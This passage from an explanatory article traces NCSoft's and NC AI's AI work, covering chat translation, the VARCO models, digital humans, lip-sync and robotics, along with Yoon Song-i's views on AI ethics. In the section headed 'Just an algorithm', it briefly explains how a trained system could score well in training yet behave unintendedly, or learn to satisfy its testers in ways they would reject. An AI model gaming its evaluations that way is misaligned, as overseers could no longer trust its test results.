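More is known about how the translator handles abuse between nationalities. It spells out the sound of a slur instead of translating its meaning. For example, a Chinese insult for Westerners that literally means "foreign devil" appears in English as "yangguizi". NCSoft wanted to convey the rest of the sentence without the demeaning part, and it treated political terms similarly.

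This protects a reader who doesn't know the word, but anyone who does will still recognise it. It also keeps players from knowing when someone has insulted them, which may prevent arguments but makes abuse harder to report.

A chatbot needs a different safeguard because it can produce abuse itself. In a 2021 study with Seoul National University, NCSoft's researchers trained a Korean dialogue model with control codes, labels that steer the kind of text a model writes. The model produced less hate speech, with no change in the quality of its conversation.

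### A digital Kim Taek-jin

In March 2023 NCSoft combined its speech and graphics work in a digital double of Kim Taek-jin. The Asia Business Daily's *NC Reveals Digital Human for the First Time at GDC 2023* (2023) reports that Yoon introduced Project M, a game in development, on stage at the Game Developers Conference in San Francisco. In the trailer, the digital Kim explained the game's world and how to play it. MMOBomb's *NCSOFT Unveils Its Digital Human Technology In New Trailer For Project M* (2023) quotes a statement in which Yoon called the double "our latest innovation".

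The voice came from the company's text-to-speech software, and Gematsu (2023) reported that a second program generated the facial expressions and lip movements from speech. NCSOFT's *The Future of Gaming Technology, Digital Human and AI* (2023) says that copying a voice required 30 minutes of recordings. NFace, its facial animation program, needed a voice and a key pose as input, and could add blinking, eye movements and simple emotions. For the face, NCSoft had a scanner that filmed an actor with many cameras synchronised to within a thousandth of a second.

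The audience saw the digital Kim in a trailer, though Asia Economy described the double as "capable of real-time communication". NCSoft called it a preview and listed conversation among its goals. The company still needed software to read a speaker's emotions, compose a reply and act it out. The Asia Business Daily's *NC, Gave Wings to Game Imagination with 'Digital Human'* (2023) also described two-way communication as still in development. The demonstration was good evidence of the company's voice and animation tools, but it did not show that NCSoft was any closer to building the AI friend of 2018.

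### The VARCO language models

A character that can hold a conversation needs a large language model (LLM), a program that learns from huge amounts of text to write new text. Until then NCSoft had made limited use of its language models. In June 2023 Daum News listed only two uses, translating game chat and analyzing customer data, and did not mention the baseball news.

On 16 August 2023 NCSOFT (2023) announced VARCO LLM, the first language model that a Korean games company had developed and released. The first versions were small and medium-sized and worked only in Korean. By 29 August Amazon's cloud service offered seven models, including one for both Korean and English, according to Amazon Web Services (2023). Customers could use them there, but NCSOFT noted that they were not open source. VARCO Studio, a set of tools built on the models, would generate pictures and text and create digital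 humans.

Lee Jae-hee, the chief research officer, said VARCO performed best among Korean models of similar size. The Korea JoongAng Daily article on Daum mentioned a favourable comparison on KoBEST, a test of reasoning in Korean. According to The Asia Business Daily's *LLaMa, HyperCLOVA X, KoGPT Released*, VARCO LLM 2.0, released in April 2024, included a small model with 7 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training.

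In September 2024 the company changed its approach and introduced Llama-VARCO, a version of Meta's openly available Llama 3.1 with improved Korean (NCSOFT, 2024). *Llama VARCO 8B Instruct*, the technical description published with the model, lists its size as 8 billion parameters. The company said the model scored highest of all models under 10 billion parameters on LogicKor, a test of reasoning and other skills in Korean.

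In the LogicKor test, a model answers a question and then a follow-up, and another AI model, in this case a version of OpenAI's GPT-4, marks the answers out of 10. NCSOFT reported scores of 8.69 for first answers, 8.95 for follow-ups and 8.82 overall. The tested model did best on understanding and writing and worst on mathematics, where its first answers averaged 6.71.

Llama-VARCO's lead over its rivals was uneven. EXAONE 3.0, a slightly smaller model from the Korean company LG, scored higher on first answers in mathematics, writing, coding and understanding, while Llama-VARCO scored higher on follow-ups in mathematics, reasoning and writing. Some of these gaps are tiny. The scores are all multiples of one-seventh, which suggests that each subject had seven questions. If so, the 0.15-point gap in mathematics is one mark on one question. The results show that Llama-VARCO was competitive among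 small Korean models in 2024, but the test had too few questions to rank close rivals reliably.

*VARCO-VISION* (2024) added images that November. The model has 14 billion parameters, works in Korean and English, and can read text in a picture or point to an object in it. Its developers also released five Korean test sets, which other researchers can use without adopting the model. By 2026 NC AI was still building language models of various sizes, but Kim Min-jae said it was not trying to compete with the big technology companies' general-purpose models.

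### Voices and faces in 2026

VARCO Voice, NC AI's current speech product, produces emotional speech in several languages. In July 2026 the International Telecommunication Union, a United Nations agency, named it a best use case at its AI for Good summit. The award also recognised a service that uses the software to help people who have difficulty speaking. The award suggests that the software has a worthwhile use, but it doesn't replace a listening test like VocGAN's.

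NC AI also plans to use the software in television. It is working with the South Korean broadcaster MBC on dubbing programmes into other languages and describing scenes for blind viewers, according to Kim (2026) in *NC AI and MBC Set Out to Revolutionize Broadcast Production with AI*. The dubbing is meant to keep each speaker's own voice.

The clearest technical progress since the digital Kim has been in lip-sync. Jang Han-yong, who heads NC AI's Physical AI Lab, explained the work at a developers' conference in June 2026, as reported in 진 (2026), *장한용 NC AI 피지컬AI랩장 "AI 립싱크 기술 완성, 음성만으로 표정 연출 제작"*. With existing systems, the deep, rumbling monster voices common in games made characters' lips tremble. Altering the voice to stop the trembling blurred the pronunciation, so animators had to repair the result by hand.

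Korean was also difficult because the lips must close completely for its "m", "b" and "p" sounds, and public training data captured this poorly. NC AI built its own equipment to record faces more precisely. It also had to stop characters from mumbling, because the same syllable can go with many mouth movements, depending on loudness and pitch, and a model that learns their average barely opens the mouth. Jang's team used a diffusion transformer, which starts from random noise and refines it into one definite movement, keeping the sharpness of the original recordings.

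The system needs only a voice, real or synthetic, to produce animation ready for a game engine. If a studio dubs a line into another language, the software can make new lip movements to match. That could save a lot of work on games sold in many countries. NC has already used the technology in parts of Aion 2.

Jang said the results were good enough to need no quality checks. Kim Min-jae, speaking about NC AI's tools in general, said that AI-generated material still needed work by experts and that his team was still trying to remove faint noise from generated sound.

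## How did Yoon explain the investment in AI, and how has it turned out?

Yoon seldom defended AI in public as an investment. From 2019 on she spoke mainly about its ethics, and the case for spending on it came from Kim and the company's publicity. The spending has produced tools that NC's developers and players use. It has also produced NC AI, a subsidiary since 2025, which also sells to outside customers. NC AI has won several research contracts, but no revenue figure for it has turned up, so it is hard to tell from outside whether the investment has paid off.

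### The case for spending

Kim argued in 2018 that AI was changing the world by learning to process data. Aju Daily quoted him as saying NCSoft would prepare "by continuously investing in AI technology". He set no target for sales or savings. In 2023 NCSoft said its research was meant to secure "future growth drivers", which could mean better games, cheaper development or selling AI to other companies. The company has since tried all three.

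In an interview with Naavik (2025), a games-industry podcast, after she had left NCSoft, Yoon came closest to making a business case for the investment. She recalled that NCSoft had records of everything its players did online, and that to someone with her training it seemed obvious to use them to predict who was losing interest and offer those players a reason to stay. Her colleagues, many of whom had been there from the start, told her she thought so because she was new to games. She introduced the ideas gradually, and by her account NCSoft eventually became the first games company with a large AI organisation.

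This is an argument for AI that brings in money quickly, since a player who stays keeps paying. It has little to do with speech synthesis or agents that fight professionals. Yoon did not say when the resistance occurred, so it may have come before or after the 2011 task force. No interview from the lab's early years has surfaced in which she argues for AI as a long-term investment.

### The AI Framework dialogues

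Her better-documented campaign began with a column, "Ethics in the AI Era", on NCSoft's blog in November 2019. Two months later, at an Aspen Institute forum in the United States, she warned against artificially designed intimacy between people and AI and called for policy guidelines, according to Kang's *NC Leading ESG Management in the Gaming Industry, Focusing on 'AI Ethics'*. This was an awkward position for an NCSoft executive, because in 2018 the head of the company's NLP Center had named an "AI friend" as one of its goals.

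In April 2021 NCSoft began publishing *AI Framework*, a year-long series of conversations between Yoon and five scholars from Harvard, Stanford and MIT. One was Fei-Fei Li, the Stanford computer scientist behind ImageNet, a collection of labelled pictures that helped start the deep learning boom. Li argued that AI needs ethics, education and philosophy as well as engineering. Rob Reich, a Stanford political scientist, wanted students to consider bias and fairness as soon as they learn the basics of algorithms. He thought it was no longer acceptable just to send interested students to a philosophy class, and predicted that ethics would become a core course in computing.

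The series had more than 1.7 million views by the time NCSoft turned it into a book in 2022, according to Choi, in *Yoon Song-i, NCSoft CSO, Publishes 'The Most Human Future' Featuring AI Vision*. In the prologue, Yoon asked for "continuous questions from many people" about living with AI and hoped for a social consensus on which values to protect. The royalties went to the NC Cultural Foundation, the company's charity, to support research on AI ethics courses. The foundation had been working on such courses with MIT and Stanford since 2020 and with Harvard since 2021.

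The dialogues also served the company's reputation. They were part of its environmental, social and governance (ESG) programme, which was run by a committee that Yoon chaired. In October 2022, NC (2022) set out an AI ethics framework under the same programme, with data privacy, freedom from bias and transparency as its three values. Lee (2022), in *NCSoft leads AI-powered ethical management*, reported that the company encrypted personal information when collecting training data, and that it had released more than ten AI papers, along with open-source code, in 2021. Lee also quoted a speech at Ewha Womans University in which Yoon called for the "right AI ethics" and a change in how the industry brings on young people. The published papers and code let outsiders check some of the research, but not how the company handles players' data.

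### "Just an algorithm"

By July 2026 Yoon was investing in AI startups from Silicon Valley. In GamesBeat's *How humans reason different from AI and why that’s an investment opportunity* she objected to the term "AI safety", because it suggests that AI is inherently dangerous. She said that AI is "just an algorithm" and that policy should deal with the people who own and use it, and with matters such as data integrity and access. Her argument is somewhat similar to her 2020 warning, since both times she cautioned people against treating software as a person.

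She is right that software has no malice and that people can do harm with it, but the researchers most worried about AI base their case on how training works, not on malice. Nobody writes a trained system's behaviour line by line. Training strengthens whatever earns a good score, and the score is only a stand-in for what the designers want. A system can therefore do well in training and then behave in ways that neither its makers nor its users intended.

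NCSoft's own lab had seen a harmless version of this in the early Blade & Soul agent, which beat rule-based opponents but could not cope with human ones. Nobody had misused the agent, but its results in training were a poor guide to how it would perform elsewhere. Such a gap makes for a dull fight in a game, but in a system that runs software or moves money without supervision, it could do real damage even if everyone involved meant well. A more capable system might also learn to satisfy its testers in ways they would reject if they understood them, and rules for users would not catch either fault.

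Yoon could answer that developers are people too, so a law requiring them to test their systems is still a law about people. That would narrow the disagreement considerably, but the regulator would have to know what to test for, and finding that out is largely the purpose of AI safety research. The objection therefore refutes her reason for dropping the term "AI safety", but not her advice on governance.

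Yoon also argued that current systems learn inefficiently. A person who sees Tetris for the first time plays sensibly after a couple of tries, while a program has to fail many times, and she thinks the architecture that would close this gap does not exist yet. NCSoft's fighting agents were inefficient in this way, needing the equivalent of four years of play for each style. The comparison slightly overstates how quickly people learn, because nobody comes to Tetris without years of handling real objects. It also concerns how much practice a system needs, not how good it eventually becomes. Her view is convenient for an investor, since a field whose best designs are still to come has room for new companies.

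### Yoon's departure

Sources conflict on when Yoon left NCSoft. The Asia Business Daily's *Yoon Song-i, Former NCSoft President, Steps Down as Chairperson* (2025) says that she gave up both the strategy post and the leadership of NC West, the American affiliate, in August 2024. The Korea Times had reported that she stopped being strategy chief in January 2024. Yoon told GamesBeat in July 2026 that she had left "about three years ago", which would mean mid-2023, but in the same answer she said she had been in her new position for about two and a half years, which points to January 2024. Most likely she left the strategy post in January and NC West in August, and the Asia Business Daily article gave the August date for both.

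Yoon resigned from the NC Cultural Foundation in the spring of 2025. Her firm, Principal Venture Partners, has a $100 million fund for AI startups and had backed more than 20 of them by July 2026. She told GamesBeat that she was looking to invest in infrastructure that would stay useful through a "bumpy road", not in game content. She also thought the industry was rushing research into products.

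### From headquarters to subsidiary

In March 2024 NCSoft put the AI Center and the NLP Center into a research headquarters of about 300 people that reported directly to Kim, according to The Asia Business Daily's *NC reorganizes AI research division... Transforms into 'Research Headquarters' directly under CEO*. Lee Yeonsu, previously head of the NLP Center, took charge, and Lee Jae-hee, the chief research officer, became an adviser. A spokesperson denied that NCSoft was cutting AI staff or investment, and said it wanted to use its existing technology to make games faster and better.

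The headquarters lasted less than a year. In October 2024, after weak results in the first half of the year, NCSoft announced that it would split off its AI research and three game studios as four subsidiaries and offer voluntary redundancies. *NCSoft to spin off AI, game divisions into four units* (Lee, 2024) reports that the company's stated reason was to develop its technologies faster. Because it came with redundancies, the plan also looks like an attempt to control costs. Unlike a research centre under the chief executive, a subsidiary has its own accounts and has to find customers.

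By mid-2025 NC AI had about 200 staff, some 160 of them researchers. It was a third smaller than the headquarters had been. Some of the other staff may have taken redundancy, and others may have stayed with the parent company. Either way, the company's assurance of March 2024 did not hold for long.

Lee Yeonsu, now chief executive of NC AI, told The Asia Business Daily that ten large Korean fashion companies used its tools, among them F&F, which sells clothes under the MLB and Discovery brands. The tools produce ideas for new products and show a garment from a shop's photograph on an AI-generated fashion model. Lee said they cut labour costs by 70 to 80 per cent where a company needs visual ideas. In a later interview with the same newspaper, she said that some 3D character work that used to take a month now took an hour.

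Kim Min-jae, NC AI's chief technology officer, was more careful when he spoke to 박 about film and television in 2026. He said producers should count the cost of people correcting AI's output before deciding whether it saves anything. NC AI's largest customer was still its parent company. NC AI offered its 3D and sound tools by subscription, and Kim said the company next needed business success.

### What players rejected

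Kim Min-jae described the AI tools on 6 July 2026, at an event held alongside the International Conference on Machine Learning. Inven Global's *NC AI CTO Kim Min-jae* (2026) reports that he began with those already in use. NC's artists and designers use AI to generate 3D models and sound effects. Other software voices a Korean script in several languages with matching lip movements, or finds old animations to reuse. Players have the chat translator and a support chatbot called NCER, which explains game updates, helps with account problems and can read a screenshot.

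He then described what had gone wrong. Artists disliked typing instructions because they normally explain an idea with sketches, reference pictures and hand gestures, and much of it gets lost in words. NC had also built a system that grounds a language model's answers in retrieved documents, but a game's world has its own history and physics, and checking strictly against real-world facts suppresses the invention a writer wants.

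The remaining failures involved players:

- **Unscripted characters.** Language models can give a character endless new dialogue. Players still preferred stories that people had carefully written.
- **Characters from photographs.** Four or five years earlier, Kim Min-jae had led a project that turned a player's photo into a game character. The likeness was accurate, but players wanted beautiful, symmetrical faces.
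- **AI voices.** Fans of "subculture" games, the Korean industry's term for anime-style titles, strongly rejected synthetic voices in place of actors, whom they follow much as others follow K-pop idols.

He gave no player numbers and did not name the games, so the size of each failure is unknown. But an executive whose company sells these tools has little reason to invent failures. The photo project is the most instructive, because he had also cited the same kind of technology to 박 to show how early NC was in generative AI. Both descriptions can be true, since the software did what the researchers intended but players didn't want it.

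The rejection of AI voices may matter more for the business. Lee Yeonsu had promoted synthetic speech partly because hiring and recording actors is slow and expensive, but the actors are part of what fans of these games pay for. Synthetic speech looks easier to sell for dubbing into languages for which a studio would never have hired actors.

### The national model contest

NC AI also tried to compete in general-purpose AI. In 2025, as part of a consortium, it won a place in a South Korean government contest to develop domestic foundation models, large models on which others can build their own software. It lost that place early in 2026, as did Naver Cloud, part of the country's biggest internet company, according to 장 (2026), in *[유미's 픽] 독파모 고배 뒤 더 잘나간다*. The contest judged both how well each model performed and how independently its team had built it, and it is impossible to tell where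 NC AI fell short without the scores.

Lee Yeonsu told her staff that they had worked under a shortage of graphics processors and that they would turn the setback into sales and investment, according to 남 (2026), in *[비욘드IT] 독파모 그 후…네이버·NC AI·모티프, 각자의 길에서 도약한다*. The shortage can't fully explain who does well in such contests. Motif Technologies, which also had limited staff and computing power, got the highest score of any team in the second round on an international index of model ability. The government also eliminated Motif, despite its score.

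### Robots and factories

NC AI has since moved towards "physical AI", AI that controls robots and other machines. Much of the work concerns world models, which learn to predict what will happen next in an environment. The work is related to games because developers train robots in simulations, which need 3D objects and places, as games do. Robots need far more practice than anyone can safely give them in a real factory. Lee Yeonsu had already talked in 2025 about building a 3D world where cars, robots and drones could learn to handle snow or a person suddenly running out.

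박 (2026), in *NC AI, 피지컬 AI '월드모델' 전담조직 신설…콘텐츠 AX와 병행*, reported in July that NC AI would set up a unit for this work in August and make it as large as the unit for games and media. The year's main agreements were these:

| 2026 | Partner or sponsor | NC AI's work |
|---|---|---|
| May | Agency for Defense Development, with Hyundai Rotem | Simulated terrain and training data for military robots |
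| May | POSCO DX | Joint development of a model for industrial robots |
| June | Hanwha Ocean | Vision software for welding robots in shipyards |
| July | Government | Leading a 49.4 billion won project on AI agents, tested in office software |
| September | Science ministry | Factory simulation and control in two provinces |

Lee (2026) explained in *AI model rivalry expands into defense sector* that defence appeals to companies like NC AI because military buyers care about security and keeping data in the country. These priorities give a Korean supplier an advantage it lacks in the open market.

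Most of these are research projects with public funding, and the POSCO DX agreement is a memorandum of understanding. The September award is for part of a programme with a total budget of 1.4 trillion won over five years. The headline of 문 (2026), *NC AI, '1조4131억원 규모' 피지컬 AI 국가 프로젝트 참여*, gives that total beside NC AI's name, but NC AI's share is not public. Lee Yeonsu said in 2025 that profit was not the only aim of government work, which also taught the company about new industries.

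The first technical results came in November with VAETKI Vision 3B, a model that interprets images and video and, at about 3 billion parameters, is small enough to run on a robot. It averaged 63.8 on three tests of spatial and robotic understanding, ahead of six public models with 2 to 8 billion parameters, according to 곽 (2026), in *엔씨 AI, 로봇용 경량 시각 AI 모델 개발…산업 현장 적용 추진*. Its average fell slightly, to 63.2, when it reasoned step by step.

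Extra training on welding data made a much larger difference. Accuracy in classifying welds rose from 41.1 to 80.9, and the score for recognising a weld's position and shape rose from 5.3 to 72.5. NC AI started from its own general model, which had already been trained on some images of welding defects, so the gain shows the value of more specialist data more than an advantage over rivals. The classifier is still wrong about one time in five, so it would also need a human inspector to check its results. NC AI had yet to put the model on working robots. 심 (2026) reported in *게임 AI로 로봇 두뇌 만든다…NC AI, 범용 모델 개발 추진* that the company was also recording the movements of humanoid robots and robot hands that month, to build one model that could control different makes of machine.

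### Where the parent's profits came from

NC itself has recovered. In the second quarter of 2026, its revenue doubled from a year earlier to 770.5 billion won, and its operating profit was 173.9 billion won. 문 (2026), in *엔씨 김택진 대표의 결단, 2년 만에 성과로…2분기 '어닝 서프라이즈'*, credits Kim's 2024 overhaul, in which he brought in a co-chief executive, promoted younger managers and concentrated on developing games. The MMORPGs Aion 2 and Lineage Classic drove the growth. In the third quarter the company made another 119.6 billion won, and casual mobile games brought in a quarter of its revenue, according to figures in *NC swings to profit, Nexon beats expectations as Krafton struggles* (Nam, 2026).

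Neither article mentions AI among the causes, though it may have helped. Parts of Aion 2 use the lab's lip-sync, and the chat translator runs in all of NC's global games. The company now makes 54 per cent of its sales abroad. Nobody has published an estimate of what either tool is worth. The cost of the AI work is also unclear, because the research spending reported for 2018 did not separate AI from graphics and sound.

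Kim promised in 2018 to keep investing in AI, and he has done so through a bad year and two reorganisations. However, the parent company's accounts do not yet show AI driving growth. Lineage Classic, which alone earned 185.5 billion won in the second quarter, succeeded by recreating the feel of a game from the early 2000s.
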